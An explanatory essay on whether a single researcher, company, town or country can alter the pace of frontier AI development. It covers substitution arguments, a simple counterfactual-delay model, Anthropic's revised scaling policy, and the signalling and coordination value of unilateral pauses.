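# Can one person, one company or one country change the course of advanced AI development?

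## How frontier AI is built and what it would mean to change its course

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. In late 2026 those systems are large language models, which learn from vast collections of text and other data and can then write, reason, operate software and work through a task for hours without help. A few companies build the leading models, and they often release new ones within days of one another.

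Many people think advanced AI development is going too fast or with too few precautions, and some of them can withdraw from it or obstruct it. A researcher can resign. A company can pause, a town can refuse a data centre, and a country can ban a kind of training or cut off a supply of chips. People have long disagreed about whether any such act makes much difference while everybody else carries on. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "difference". This section therefore begins with what AI development consists of and what an act of restraint takes away from it.

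### Compute, methods, people and money

*When AI builds itself*, a mid-2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Both draw on the same four inputs.

Compute, the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI systems, is the easiest input to count. Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. More than 70% of it is in the United States, according to an Epoch estimate in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

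AI developers spend most of their money on compute. Josh You of Epoch reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the capital comes from a few very large technology firms. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had a combined $230 billion of capital expenditure in that same quarter, according to Understanding AI, up 118% from a year earlier. Customers also supply a growing part. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualized from recent sales, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, though the Anthropic figure rests on a press report.

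Investors are also backing much younger companies, some of which have tiny staffs and no product yet. Kiplinger's *AI Start-Ups Keep Soaring Higher* lists Thinking Machines Lab at a valuation of $45 billion and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, and notes that most start-up money goes on computing power. If a big developer closed tomorrow, its staff could easily find new investors.

Methods are the designs and training recipes that turn compute into capability. A few have been large steps, such as the Transformer, the network design that underlies all current frontier models, and mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by activating only part of the network for each input. Anthropic holds that ideas of this size arrive years apart and that progress in between is mostly incremental: developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This is one company's view of its own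 field. If most progress comes from tools and resources, losing any one person's insight would probably not delay it for long. If most progress comes from the rare large steps, the absence of one group could delay it by years.

Methods also spread from one developer to another through publications, products, copying or staff moves. The progress that others gain this way is called spillover. A rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works.

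The role of skilled people is changing quickly. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that humans are left mainly with judging which problems matter and which results to trust. Its evidence on how well models can make such judgements is mixed. At 129 moments where a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model graded the proposals in both cases. People with good research judgement therefore still seem scarce. Governments also affect their supply. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points to a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, and to a suspension of green-card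 filings by Microsoft and other firms.

Under recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build their own successors. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that point, but it expects that the pace of progress would then depend almost entirely on compute and on how efficiently the systems could use it. A researcher's resignation would then presumably matter less, and control over chips would matter more.

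### The stages of a model's development

Developers begin building a frontier model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous dataset. This stage uses the most computing power. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but few useful behaviours. Developers then give it post-training, partly through examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. They test the model for abilities and dangers, add safeguards, and release it to some or all customers. After that, it runs on data-centre chips every time somebody uses it.

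A company can stop one stage of AI development and continue the others. *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first new base model since GPT-4.5; the versions in between added post-training to the same base model. A company in that position could have announced a halt to pretraining and still released better models for many months.

A model's performance also depends on how much compute it uses when it runs. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the firm's composite index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much per task. A restriction on training alone would not limit this gain.

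A developer can also show restraint at the last stage, when it releases a model. OpenAI limited its security model GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. Such a limit changes who can use a capability, but the developer still has it and can build on it. The effect of a "pause" that a company announces therefore depends a lot on which of these stages it covers.

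### The leading developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading developers of frontier AI. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, PYMNTS reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and it took second place, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a slight improvement on Carbon. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates all these releases between 9 and 18 November.

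The ranking of the top models depends on the effort setting, the benchmark and the subject. The newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* notes that the top models tie at 62 when Fable 5.2 runs at a lower effort setting. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra comes first on GDPx, a benchmark of high-value professional work from the research firm SemiAnalysis. An earlier Epoch comparison, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave the previous Astra model a record score in mathematics but placed it behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. All of these rankings cover released models, and a company may have a stronger one in internal use.

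The leading group has changed less than the ranking within it. The same three companies were already nearly level in January, when The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described a three-way tie.

Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States are behind the leaders, as are China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Several of these developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. In October the best models with published weights scored 26 points below the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index. Nobody can withdraw these models, so the rest of the world would still have at least their capabilities if the leaders stopped.

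### Who can act, and on what

The acts in dispute differ mainly in how much of this machinery they touch.

An individual who resigns or refuses to work on a project withdraws one person's skill from one employer. A protester outside the company has no labor to withdraw and has to rely on changing other people's opinions. A company that stops frontier development withdraws its staff, methods, money and chips from that work together, at least until they go somewhere else. If it stops without any promise that others will do the same, this is called unilateral restraint.

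A town or county can affect only compute, usually through a moratorium, a temporary ban on building data centres. This limits future capacity in one place, but developers can still build elsewhere, which regulators call leakage. A national government can affect every input inside its borders and some outside them, through export rules for chips, visa policy, or a ban on training above a certain size. Because so much of the world's compute is in the United States, an American law would have a much larger effect than an identical law elsewhere.

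### What counts as changing the trajectory

Changing the course of frontier AI means changing when particular capabilities arrive, who builds them first, or what safeguards they have. An action can change one of these without changing the others.

Anthropic says that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint one. But changing the front-runner could be a large effect. If the next developer in line is more careless or answers to a different government, who leads may matter more than whether advances come a few months sooner or later. Anthropic is also one of the companies that would have to pause, so it has an interest in concluding that pausing alone achieves little.

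Safeguards can improve without changing when models are released or which developers lead. A developer might spend three weeks on extra security testing and still release its model on the planned date, because the testing ran alongside other work. A rival might then copy the tests, in which case the spillover would favour caution.

Even if a resignation or a local ban delays nothing by itself, it might also make a later national law more likely, by drawing attention or by showing politicians that voters care. These effects could be the largest of all, and they are the hardest to trace. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in an election in which many candidates ran against data centres, and observers expect the new majorities to take up AI regulation early, according to Understanding AI. No one knows how much any one town's fight contributed to that.

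An act's effect on when a capability arrives can at least be partly calculated. Counterfactual delay is how much later the capability arrives than it would have without the act. This can be shorter than the act itself, though the two are easy to confuse. A company that stops for a year delays AI by a year only if nobody else could have got there sooner.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose the leading company is d months ahead of its nearest rival and both normally advance at the same pace, so we can measure progress in months at that pace. If the leader carries on, it will reach some level of capability in T months. If it stops for good, the rival has to make T + d months of progress to reach that level, because it starts d months further back.

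It may also move more slowly than before, since it has lost a source of ideas. Say that the leader's work supplied a share c of everyone's progress through spillover. Some of that contribution survives the closure, because staff, money and chips move to companies that continue. Call the share that moves r, for reabsorption. The lost part is then c(1 − r), the rival's pace falls to 1 − c(1 − r) of what it was, and the level arrives after

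(T + d) / (1 − c(1 − r)) months.

Subtracting T gives the counterfactual delay. The table shows this delay for a level that the leader would have reached in two years (T = 24).

| Lead d | Contribution c | Reabsorbed r | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | any | 2 months |
| 2 months | 15% | 0 | 6.6 months |
| 2 months | 15% | 80% | 2.8 months |
| 0 | 15% | 0 | 4.2 months |
| 0 | 15% | 80% | 0.7 months |

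These values are illustrations, not estimates. The bottom two rows describe a company that was not leading when it stopped. Its d is zero, so it can delay the frontier only by ending its contributions to others.

The lead adds a fixed d months to the delay, however distant the target, while the delay from losing the leader's contribution, c, grows with T. In the 6.6-month case, two months come from the lead and 4.6 from the slower pace. For a level four years away, the slower pace would account for almost nine months. When a pause is temporary, the lead caps the delay. If c is zero and the leader is two months ahead, a six-month pause delays the frontier by two months, because the rival gets there before the leader has caught up again.

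All three quantities can vary. The lead depends on the capability, as the split between mathematics and software engineering suggests. The contribution would be small for a company doing what everyone else does, but large for one pursuing a direction that others had dismissed. Reabsorption depends partly on the stopped company's choices. If it lets its cloud contracts lapse while chips are scarce, rivals will probably take up the capacity at once, but they can't use data centres that it keeps and leaves idle. The formula also omits growth in the world's chip stock. Chips that accumulate during a slowdown could let developers make up some of the lost time later.

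A bigger omission is that the rivals' pace changes only in response to lost spillover. Real companies would also react to the leader's decision. They might speed up to win its customers and investors and take first place. They might slow down because they face less pressure from the leader, or because its decision persuades them or their governments that the danger is real. Even small reactions are enough to outweigh the other effects. In the case with 80% reabsorption, rivals who work 12% faster cancel the 2.8-month delay completely, and rivals who work 12% slower extend it to about six and a half months. Executives' statements are a poor guide to how their companies would react. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower progress, but IBTimes Australia found that the companies'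 product releases in early October "did not look like a pause".

The same terms, slightly redefined, apply to the other acts. When one researcher resigns, the employer carries on, so d is zero, c is that person's contribution to the field, and r is how much of that contribution a replacement or a new employer recovers. For a country, d is the gap between its best developer and the best one abroad, c is the combined contribution of all its developers, and r is the share of their people and capital that emigrates. For a town, r is the capacity that builders put up elsewhere.

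Most of the argument over single acts is about these terms, even when nobody states them. People who say that others will fill the gap are assuming a short lead, a modest contribution and high reabsorption. People who think one company or one scientist can matter are usually pointing to a contribution that others could not soon replace, or expect the act to change how others behave. People who hope for joint, binding limits are concerned almost entirely with the response. If the leader's exit somehow led every rival to work at half speed, the 2.8 months in the table would become about 30.

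## The view that others fill the gap

The usual reply to a proposal to stop working on AI is that another person or company will do the work instead. Dario Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful systems is "incredibly simple" and that they emerge almost by themselves from the right data and enough raw computation. He argued, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." If every company in the democratic countries stopped, whether by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian countries to "simply keep going", because nobody could make them stop.

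Marina Favaro and Jack Clark drew a milder conclusion in *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic in June 2026. They said that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would change the front-runner without creating the "wider deliberative process" that the world lacks. They did not estimate how much time a lone pause would gain, nor did they say that it would gain none.

### What the argument assumes

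Substitution means that others do the work that a person, company or country has stopped doing. For it to cancel out an act of restraint, roughly four things have to be true:

1. The methods for building frontier models are widely known, or others can soon work them out.
2. Several well-funded developers are close to the leader.
3. Customers and investors keep paying for better models after one developer stops.
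4. The staff, chips and money that this developer gives up can move to those who continue.

If all four hold, removing one developer changes who leads much more than it changes when capabilities arrive.

There is good evidence for the claim about methods. Several companies have built models of similar ability, so the main recipe can't be much of a secret. This is weaker evidence about the next step. Anthropic itself describes a possible future, which it considers unlikely, in which more data and chips do not produce good research judgement and progress has to wait for a new idea as important as the Transformer. If that happened, the argument would be much weaker, because nobody can copy an idea that no one has had yet. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I do not understand Dario’s thought process or strategy really*, similarly objects that the point about China works only for someone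 who thinks the path to greater capability is straightforward.

There is more dispute about how close the developers are to each other. The November 2026 releases, days apart and within a few points of each other, suggest that OpenAI or Google could soon take Anthropic's place. Two months earlier, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier, that others would struggle to catch up, and that China was too far behind to threaten the West's lead. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes American laboratories and officials who fear that a unilateral slowdown would give the lead to China, where models with published weights are closing the gap. If Alberto is right about China, an American company that stops will lose its place to another American company, and the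 warning about authoritarian states has little bearing on whether it should stop.

Investors would almost certainly keep funding AI for a while. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But investors might pull back if the leading company stopped because it thought its own product was dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects to treating demand as a fact of nature. He says that new technologies follow money, that regulation changes where the money is, and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. His objection supports the case that governments can change AI's course more than the case that companies can, since a company that stops leaves other companies' incentives in place.

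The assumption that resources can move is the weakest of the four when the act crosses a border, as Amodei's own essay shows. He says that authoritarian countries would keep going, but proposes to slow them down by "a few years" by denying them chips and the machines that make chips. Democratic countries could then use this time to build AI more carefully. In a footnote he says that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". So even if the formula is simple, it requires an enormous amount of computation, which he believes a government can keep from a rival for years. His argument that others would fill the gap therefore applies to builders who stop building, but not to whoever controls a supply that builders need.

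Even for builders, "nearly as fast" implies some delay, and most of the disagreement is over whether that delay is two weeks or a year.

### A researcher, a company and a place

Substitution is most plausible when one researcher leaves. A famous laboratory has plenty of applicants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates. The employer loses only the difference between the person who left and the next-best candidate, which is often small.

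The next-best candidate for a departing researcher's job probably comes from another job in AI, which somebody else then has to fill, and so on. Unless a newcomer eventually enters the field, it has one person fewer. Hiring a replacement therefore makes up for the loss to the employer better than the loss to AI development as a whole, although one ordinary researcher is a very small part of the whole. A researcher whose ideas nobody else was pursuing may be impossible to replace.

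A company that stops removes far more work at once than one person does, but its customers can switch to another supplier quickly, and a rival would probably overtake it with its next release. Many people inside the companies accept this reasoning. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed in July 2026 by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, asked the US government to support an international means of slowing AI. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

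Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the game in which each player does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped. The comparison explains why companies don't stop, but it doesn't show that stopping would be useless. A player who stops alone does worse than by carrying on, but the two players together may still end up better off than if neither had stopped. People often offer evidence that stopping alone would hurt a company as if it proved that stopping alone would have no effect on the rest of the world.

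Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contends that commercial rivals "rarely hold back" and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. This is a good reason to expect other developers to carry on if one company stops, and perhaps to cut corners, but it does not show how soon they would reach the capabilities that company was working towards.

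The argument applies to a town that refuses a data centre as long as another site has land and electricity. Customers use the machines over a network and rarely care where they are. In his January essay, Amodei counts data-centre bans among the proposals that wouldn't address the real concerns about AI, though he is discussing public complaints such as water use, not the pace of development.

The argument is harder to apply to a country. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology-policy analyst, told the magazine Reason that if bad actors abroad built an AI capable of killing everyone, "no [American] law will matter". That is true if foreign developers can build such an AI by themselves. But if they depend on American chips or copy American methods, an American law could affect whether or when they build it. Foreign developers also could not take over America's data centres the way one American company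 can take over another's cloud contract.

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece by Miller in the *Washington Examiner*, argues that a country cut off from advanced chips can build its own. After the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, he writes, the Chinese government put billions of dollars into its own chip industry, which has become an "increasingly ferocious competitor". This would be substitution by a supplier that couldn't compete before. But China would still need years to turn that spending into a replacement, and Amodei hopes to use that delay.

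### The claim that restraint does harm

People who make this argument often add a stronger one, that when careful people stop, the least careful gain influence, so restraint makes AI more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

Favaro and Clark think that slowing AI would probably be good if it could really be done, but that a slowdown which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules for tying its development of AI to safeguards, gives the fullest version of this argument. It says that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others trained and released models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, presumably because much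 of this research requires access to the most capable models.

The company used this reasoning to change its rules. Earlier versions of the policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

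GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, gives the change qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It says that admitting to constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, and that the overall effect will depend on how other companies react. However, the change may reduce the pressure to work on safety measures. A person who helped to devise such policies in 2023 explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on these measures, since falling short of a public standard would be embarrassing. This pressure acts on one company at a time, and it is presumably weaker for a company that has reserved the right to carry on without the measures. Anthropic hopes to keep some of the pressure by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress towards them.

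Some writers make the harm claim about countries too. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Mittelsteadt worries that American regulation could stop well-meaning people from using AI for defence. The equivalent claim about individuals is that if everyone who worries about AI resigns, only people who don't worry will remain.

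Amodei's view of slowing down has changed more than his view of slowing down alone. In January he saw a path only to a "slight moderation" of AI development. By September he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and he wanted companies and governments to slow down together. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had by then delayed its next pretraining run until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

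### Why the two claims pull apart

People often claim both that stopping would make no difference and that it would put somebody worse in charge. These claims are consistent if the first is only about timing. A capability might arrive in the same month either way, but with weaker safeguards if the more careful developer had stopped. But developers aren't interchangeable if replacing one with another would be harmful. And if it matters a lot who leads, then a single company's decision to stop also matters a lot, even if the effect is bad.

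The claim that stopping causes no delay and the claim that it does harm both require rivals who are able and willing to continue, so both depend on widely known methods and lasting demand. Close rivals support the first claim, but they support the second only if the rival that takes over is less careful than the company that stopped. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, so its withdrawal would do this kind of harm mainly if one of them were clearly less careful. If both were careful, a reckless developer two years behind would still trail them after Anthropic left.

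The movement of staff counts somewhat against the harm claim. If a careful company closes and its people join a competitor, the competitor gains engineers who can make its models more capable, but it also gains safety researchers and perhaps some of their habits. For the world to lose the closed company's safety research, as Anthropic fears, the safety researchers would have to find it much harder than the engineers to continue their work elsewhere. That could well happen, because a competitor in a hurry may want only the engineers. But it is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from the general claim that resources move.

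Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful leader would run a 5% risk of disaster in reaching some level of capability, that its rival would run a 7% risk, and that each month of delay lowers either risk by half a percentage point because safety research has longer to catch up. Leaving aside the benefits lost by waiting, the leader makes the world safer by stopping only if this causes a delay of more than four months. In the earlier example of a company with a two-month lead, the delay was 2.8 months when most of its resources moved to rivals. Stopping would then do harm, because the risk would be 5.6% instead of 5%. When none of its resources moved, the delay was 6.6 months, and the risk would fall to 3.7%. If the rival were just as careful as the leader, even a week's delay would help slightly.

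So the claim that a leader does harm by withdrawing is strongest when others would replace nearly all of its work and be much less careful. If they would replace only part of it, the delay may be worth more than the leader's carefulness was.

Amodei accepts much of this. His November essay says that in a world with many builders, how they build AI "matters enormously", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the builders are interchangeable. He also concedes that being the leading company "accelerates the field". If Anthropic speeds up its rivals by being ahead, they would presumably go more slowly without it, so "nearly as fast" may understate the delay. His case for Anthropic's existence depends on the company making a difference, so he can argue that its withdrawal would be bad but can't consistently claim that it would change nothing.

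The substitution argument is about the consequences of refusing to take part, so it doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. The forum comment on Amodei's strategy argues that you are not free to do it yourself "just because someone else might ignite the atmosphere". Many people would refuse to take part in something they thought might kill everyone, whether or not their refusal prevented it.

### An argument from people who gain by continuing

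Most of the prominent people who make this argument run or work for AI companies. When Favaro and Clark published their essay in June, Anthropic had just been valued at $965 billion and had confidentially filed three days earlier to sell shares to the public, Dawn reports. It listed the shares in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

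Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out how closely the June essay followed the filing. Scientific American observes that Anthropic was calling for brakes in a race in which it was a front-runner, and Miller suspects Amodei of wanting a "protective moat" around his business. These criticisms are mostly about the call for everyone to slow down, which could preserve the leader's position. Refusing to stop alone serves the same interest, because a leading company gives up very little by offering to stop only if everyone else does.

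Amodei has answered the charge of self-interest by saying that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He may be right about the warnings, which could put off customers, but his reply does not address the substitution argument, which does not hurt Anthropic's business and gives it a reason to continue. OpenAI also places the responsibility elsewhere, saying in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

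A motive for making an argument is not evidence that it is false. Whether chips and engineers can move to a rival doesn't depend on who makes the claim, and people inside the companies probably know more about this than anyone else. Homeland Security Newswire, which does not sell AI models, also expects competitors to continue.

The motive does suggest where to look for mistakes. Executives who want to continue are likely to overestimate how fast rivals would catch up, underestimate how much those rivals learn from them, and think their own company is the careful one. If every leading developer thinks it is the careful one, each can cite the harm claim as a reason to continue, and at least some must be wrong. The prediction in Anthropic's scaling policy deserves particular scrutiny because it releases the company from a promise it used to make and, by Anthropic's own account, nobody has yet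 seen it come true.

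## The view that a single actor can matter

People who think one company or scientist can change the course of AI mostly accept that others would carry on if somebody stopped, but doubt that they would carry on as fast, or in the same way, after seeing it.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, made an early case for taking this view seriously. She complained that people treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited. They count a delay that can't last forever as no delay, and call a rule worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, who expected that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He offered this as grounds for despair, but Grace thinks a year is a lot. Eight billion people would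 have another year to work on the problem or change their minds about it, and they might use it to gain more time.

The argument became more specific in June 2026, after Anthropic's essay had played down the value of pausing alone. Some readers answered that Anthropic should stop anyway, perhaps for three months, put all its resources into safety work and let outsiders check that it had done so. Others thought the company would lose its influence by doing this. The case for stopping alone rests on four mechanisms, each of which could work even if the others failed.

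### Rivals learn from the leader

When a leading company shows that an approach works, its rivals can stop spending money on the alternatives. So if the leader stops, its rivals slow down somewhat too.

People who hold this view often cite o1, the model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. Many researchers had experimented with this idea, but the field invested heavily in it only after a striking demonstration. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model about four months later. It may have moved that quickly because it learned something valuable from OpenAI's release, or because it was nearly there already, in which case OpenAI's absence would have made little difference to it.

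The mechanism works only if rivals learn something from the leader's releases that they would not soon learn by themselves or from each other. This condition is hard to meet when three companies are nearly level. If Anthropic stopped, Google could still learn from OpenAI. Because the companies' contributions overlap, losing one of them would set the field back less than a third as much as losing all three. Some people guess that losing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would set the field back by a year or two, and others guess five to ten years, but nobody has done much to support either figure. On this reasoning, the first company's decision to stop matters largely because it makes all three more likely to stop.

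The effect of a pause also depends on what the company stops. If it withholds a model but announces what the model can do, rivals still learn that those capabilities are possible. A company can also reduce spillover without pausing. Grace suggests that laboratories could slow one another by publishing less of their useful research.

If an AI company closed, its rivals would still know how to train models with the current method, which is the best reply to the argument about lost spillover. But the loss would mainly affect advances that nobody has made yet.

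Safety research also spills over to other developers, which bears on the claim that careful companies do harm by withdrawing. Grace built a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half of your safety work carries over to its systems. If you put everything into safety, your chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. That is still your best choice in the model, because it is better for the opponent to win with half of your safety work than for you to have a 50% chance of winning with none. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good and that the answer depends on the parameters. It would change if the winner ignored your research, or if you could no longer afford to do any.

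### Bets that nobody else was making

People can neglect a line of work for years even though it would have succeeded. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939. The demand was there, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

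The equivalent claim about AI is that the scaling of language models depended on OpenAI. The company spent heavily on making these models larger when many academics doubted that size would achieve much. On this view, without that spending, scaling might have stayed unfashionable for years or even decades, as neural networks once did. Nobody would have gained practical experience with enormous clusters of chips, and chip makers would have had less reason to design for them. Another version of the claim is that progress depended on a handful of people. If Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT model, had done something else, it is unclear whether someone would have had the same idea a month later.

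OpenAI's bet might have brought today's systems forward by a few years, if Google would otherwise have gone on treating large language models mainly as research. Decades seems too long, because Google researchers had invented the Transformer in 2017, and the company had money, chips and language models of its own before ChatGPT made them famous. But without the rush of investment that ChatGPT set off, Google could quite plausibly have kept them mainly as research. The estimate of a few years is an educated guess, and the people who make it usually rely on their memories of how sceptical the field was.

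Path dependence gives someone this much influence only if they are pursuing a direction that others neglect and that hasn't visibly succeeded yet. OpenAI could perhaps have delayed large language models in 2019 by losing interest in them, but it can't now, because every investor has seen that they make money. The claim about OpenAI therefore gives little support to the idea that a company could delay the current approach by stopping in 2026.

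This mechanism might still apply to whichever neglected idea turns out to matter next. Only the people working on that idea could hold it back, and they would have to do so quietly, since announcing that they had found something too dangerous to pursue would attract competitors. If they succeeded, hardly anyone would know, so a shortage of famous examples isn't strong evidence against the mechanism, though it isn't evidence for it either. But several groups often have the same idea independently, in which case one group's silence only delays the idea until another group discloses it.

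### A pause as evidence

A company loses little by warning about AI, and the warning may even make its products sound impressive. If it halted its main business, it would lose money, staff and its position, so other people would have more reason to believe that it is sincere.

Suppose a government official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has discovered a serious danger. She thinks the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if it had, and 60% if it hadn't, because warnings bring publicity. A warning should therefore raise her estimate only to 27%. She thinks the company would halt development 30% of the time if it had found such a danger, but only 3% if it hadn't, so a halt should raise her estimate from 20% to 71%.

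The marketing objection is that the 3% is too low. If the official suspects a stunt and puts the figure at 15%, a halt raises her estimate only to 33%. Critics had already suspected commercial motives behind Anthropic's call in June for the option of a global pause. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) describes that call as perhaps the crispest such statement Anthropic had yet made, but the company gave up nothing by making it. An actual halt would be harder to dismiss as marketing.

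Some supporters of a halt weaken this argument by adding that a halt need not hurt Anthropic's business. They note that the company seemed to gain more than it lost when it resisted the US government's demand to allow any legal use of Claude. This point may help persuade investors to accept a pause, but outsiders learn less from a refusal if it is profitable.

The same people point to Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially withheld from general release in 2026 because of its hacking abilities. Afterwards Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, called for a German AI safety institute. It is hard to tell how much of this reaction came from Anthropic's restraint and how much from the model's hacking abilities. Financial institutions with large security budgets were also telling the US Treasury that the model mattered. Mythos posed a specific danger that other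 experts could understand and partly fix. A company that stopped because of a general fear of losing control would send a much vaguer message.

Drastic action can go badly when it isn't explained. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he was back within days. A company that paused development would be more persuasive if it began with a model that it had found to be dangerous and had tried hard to fix. It would let outside testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute check the finding, show its rivals the evidence, ask whether they had seen anything similar, and then take a specific proposal to legislators. But the evidence most likely to convince a rival might also teach it how to build the dangerous system, which could undo some of the benefit of convincing it.

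Even a convincing signal may not hold people's attention for long. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) recalls the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and notes that three years later humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This explains why people take the next warning less seriously, though it doesn't refute a warning about more capable systems. A company that paused for three months and resumed without much to report could also make later warnings less persuasive. A law or a new institute would outlast the attention that produced it, so a lot depends on whether a government can act in those few months and whether anyone has a workable proposal ready.

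### Making the next refusal easier

The first company to stop has to persuade its directors and investors that stopping is reasonable. The second can point to the first, and its employees can ask why it hasn't stopped too. Grace stresses that people coordinate all the time without signing anything. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who think they look better, because it isn't done. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

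Stopping without an agreement may have a legal advantage. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to pause. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement with its competitors, and presumably neither has a rival that later decides independently to stop.

For one refusal to encourage another, somebody else must already be half willing and mainly afraid of going alone. Grace shows with a small game that this is possible even among selfish players. Each of two players can build a powerful AI at a cost of one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have, which is worth ten units each. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. Your average results are then:

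| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by building whatever the other does, only if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by building if it expects its rival to build and holding back if it expects its rival to hold back. Above 90%, each does best by holding back whatever the other does.

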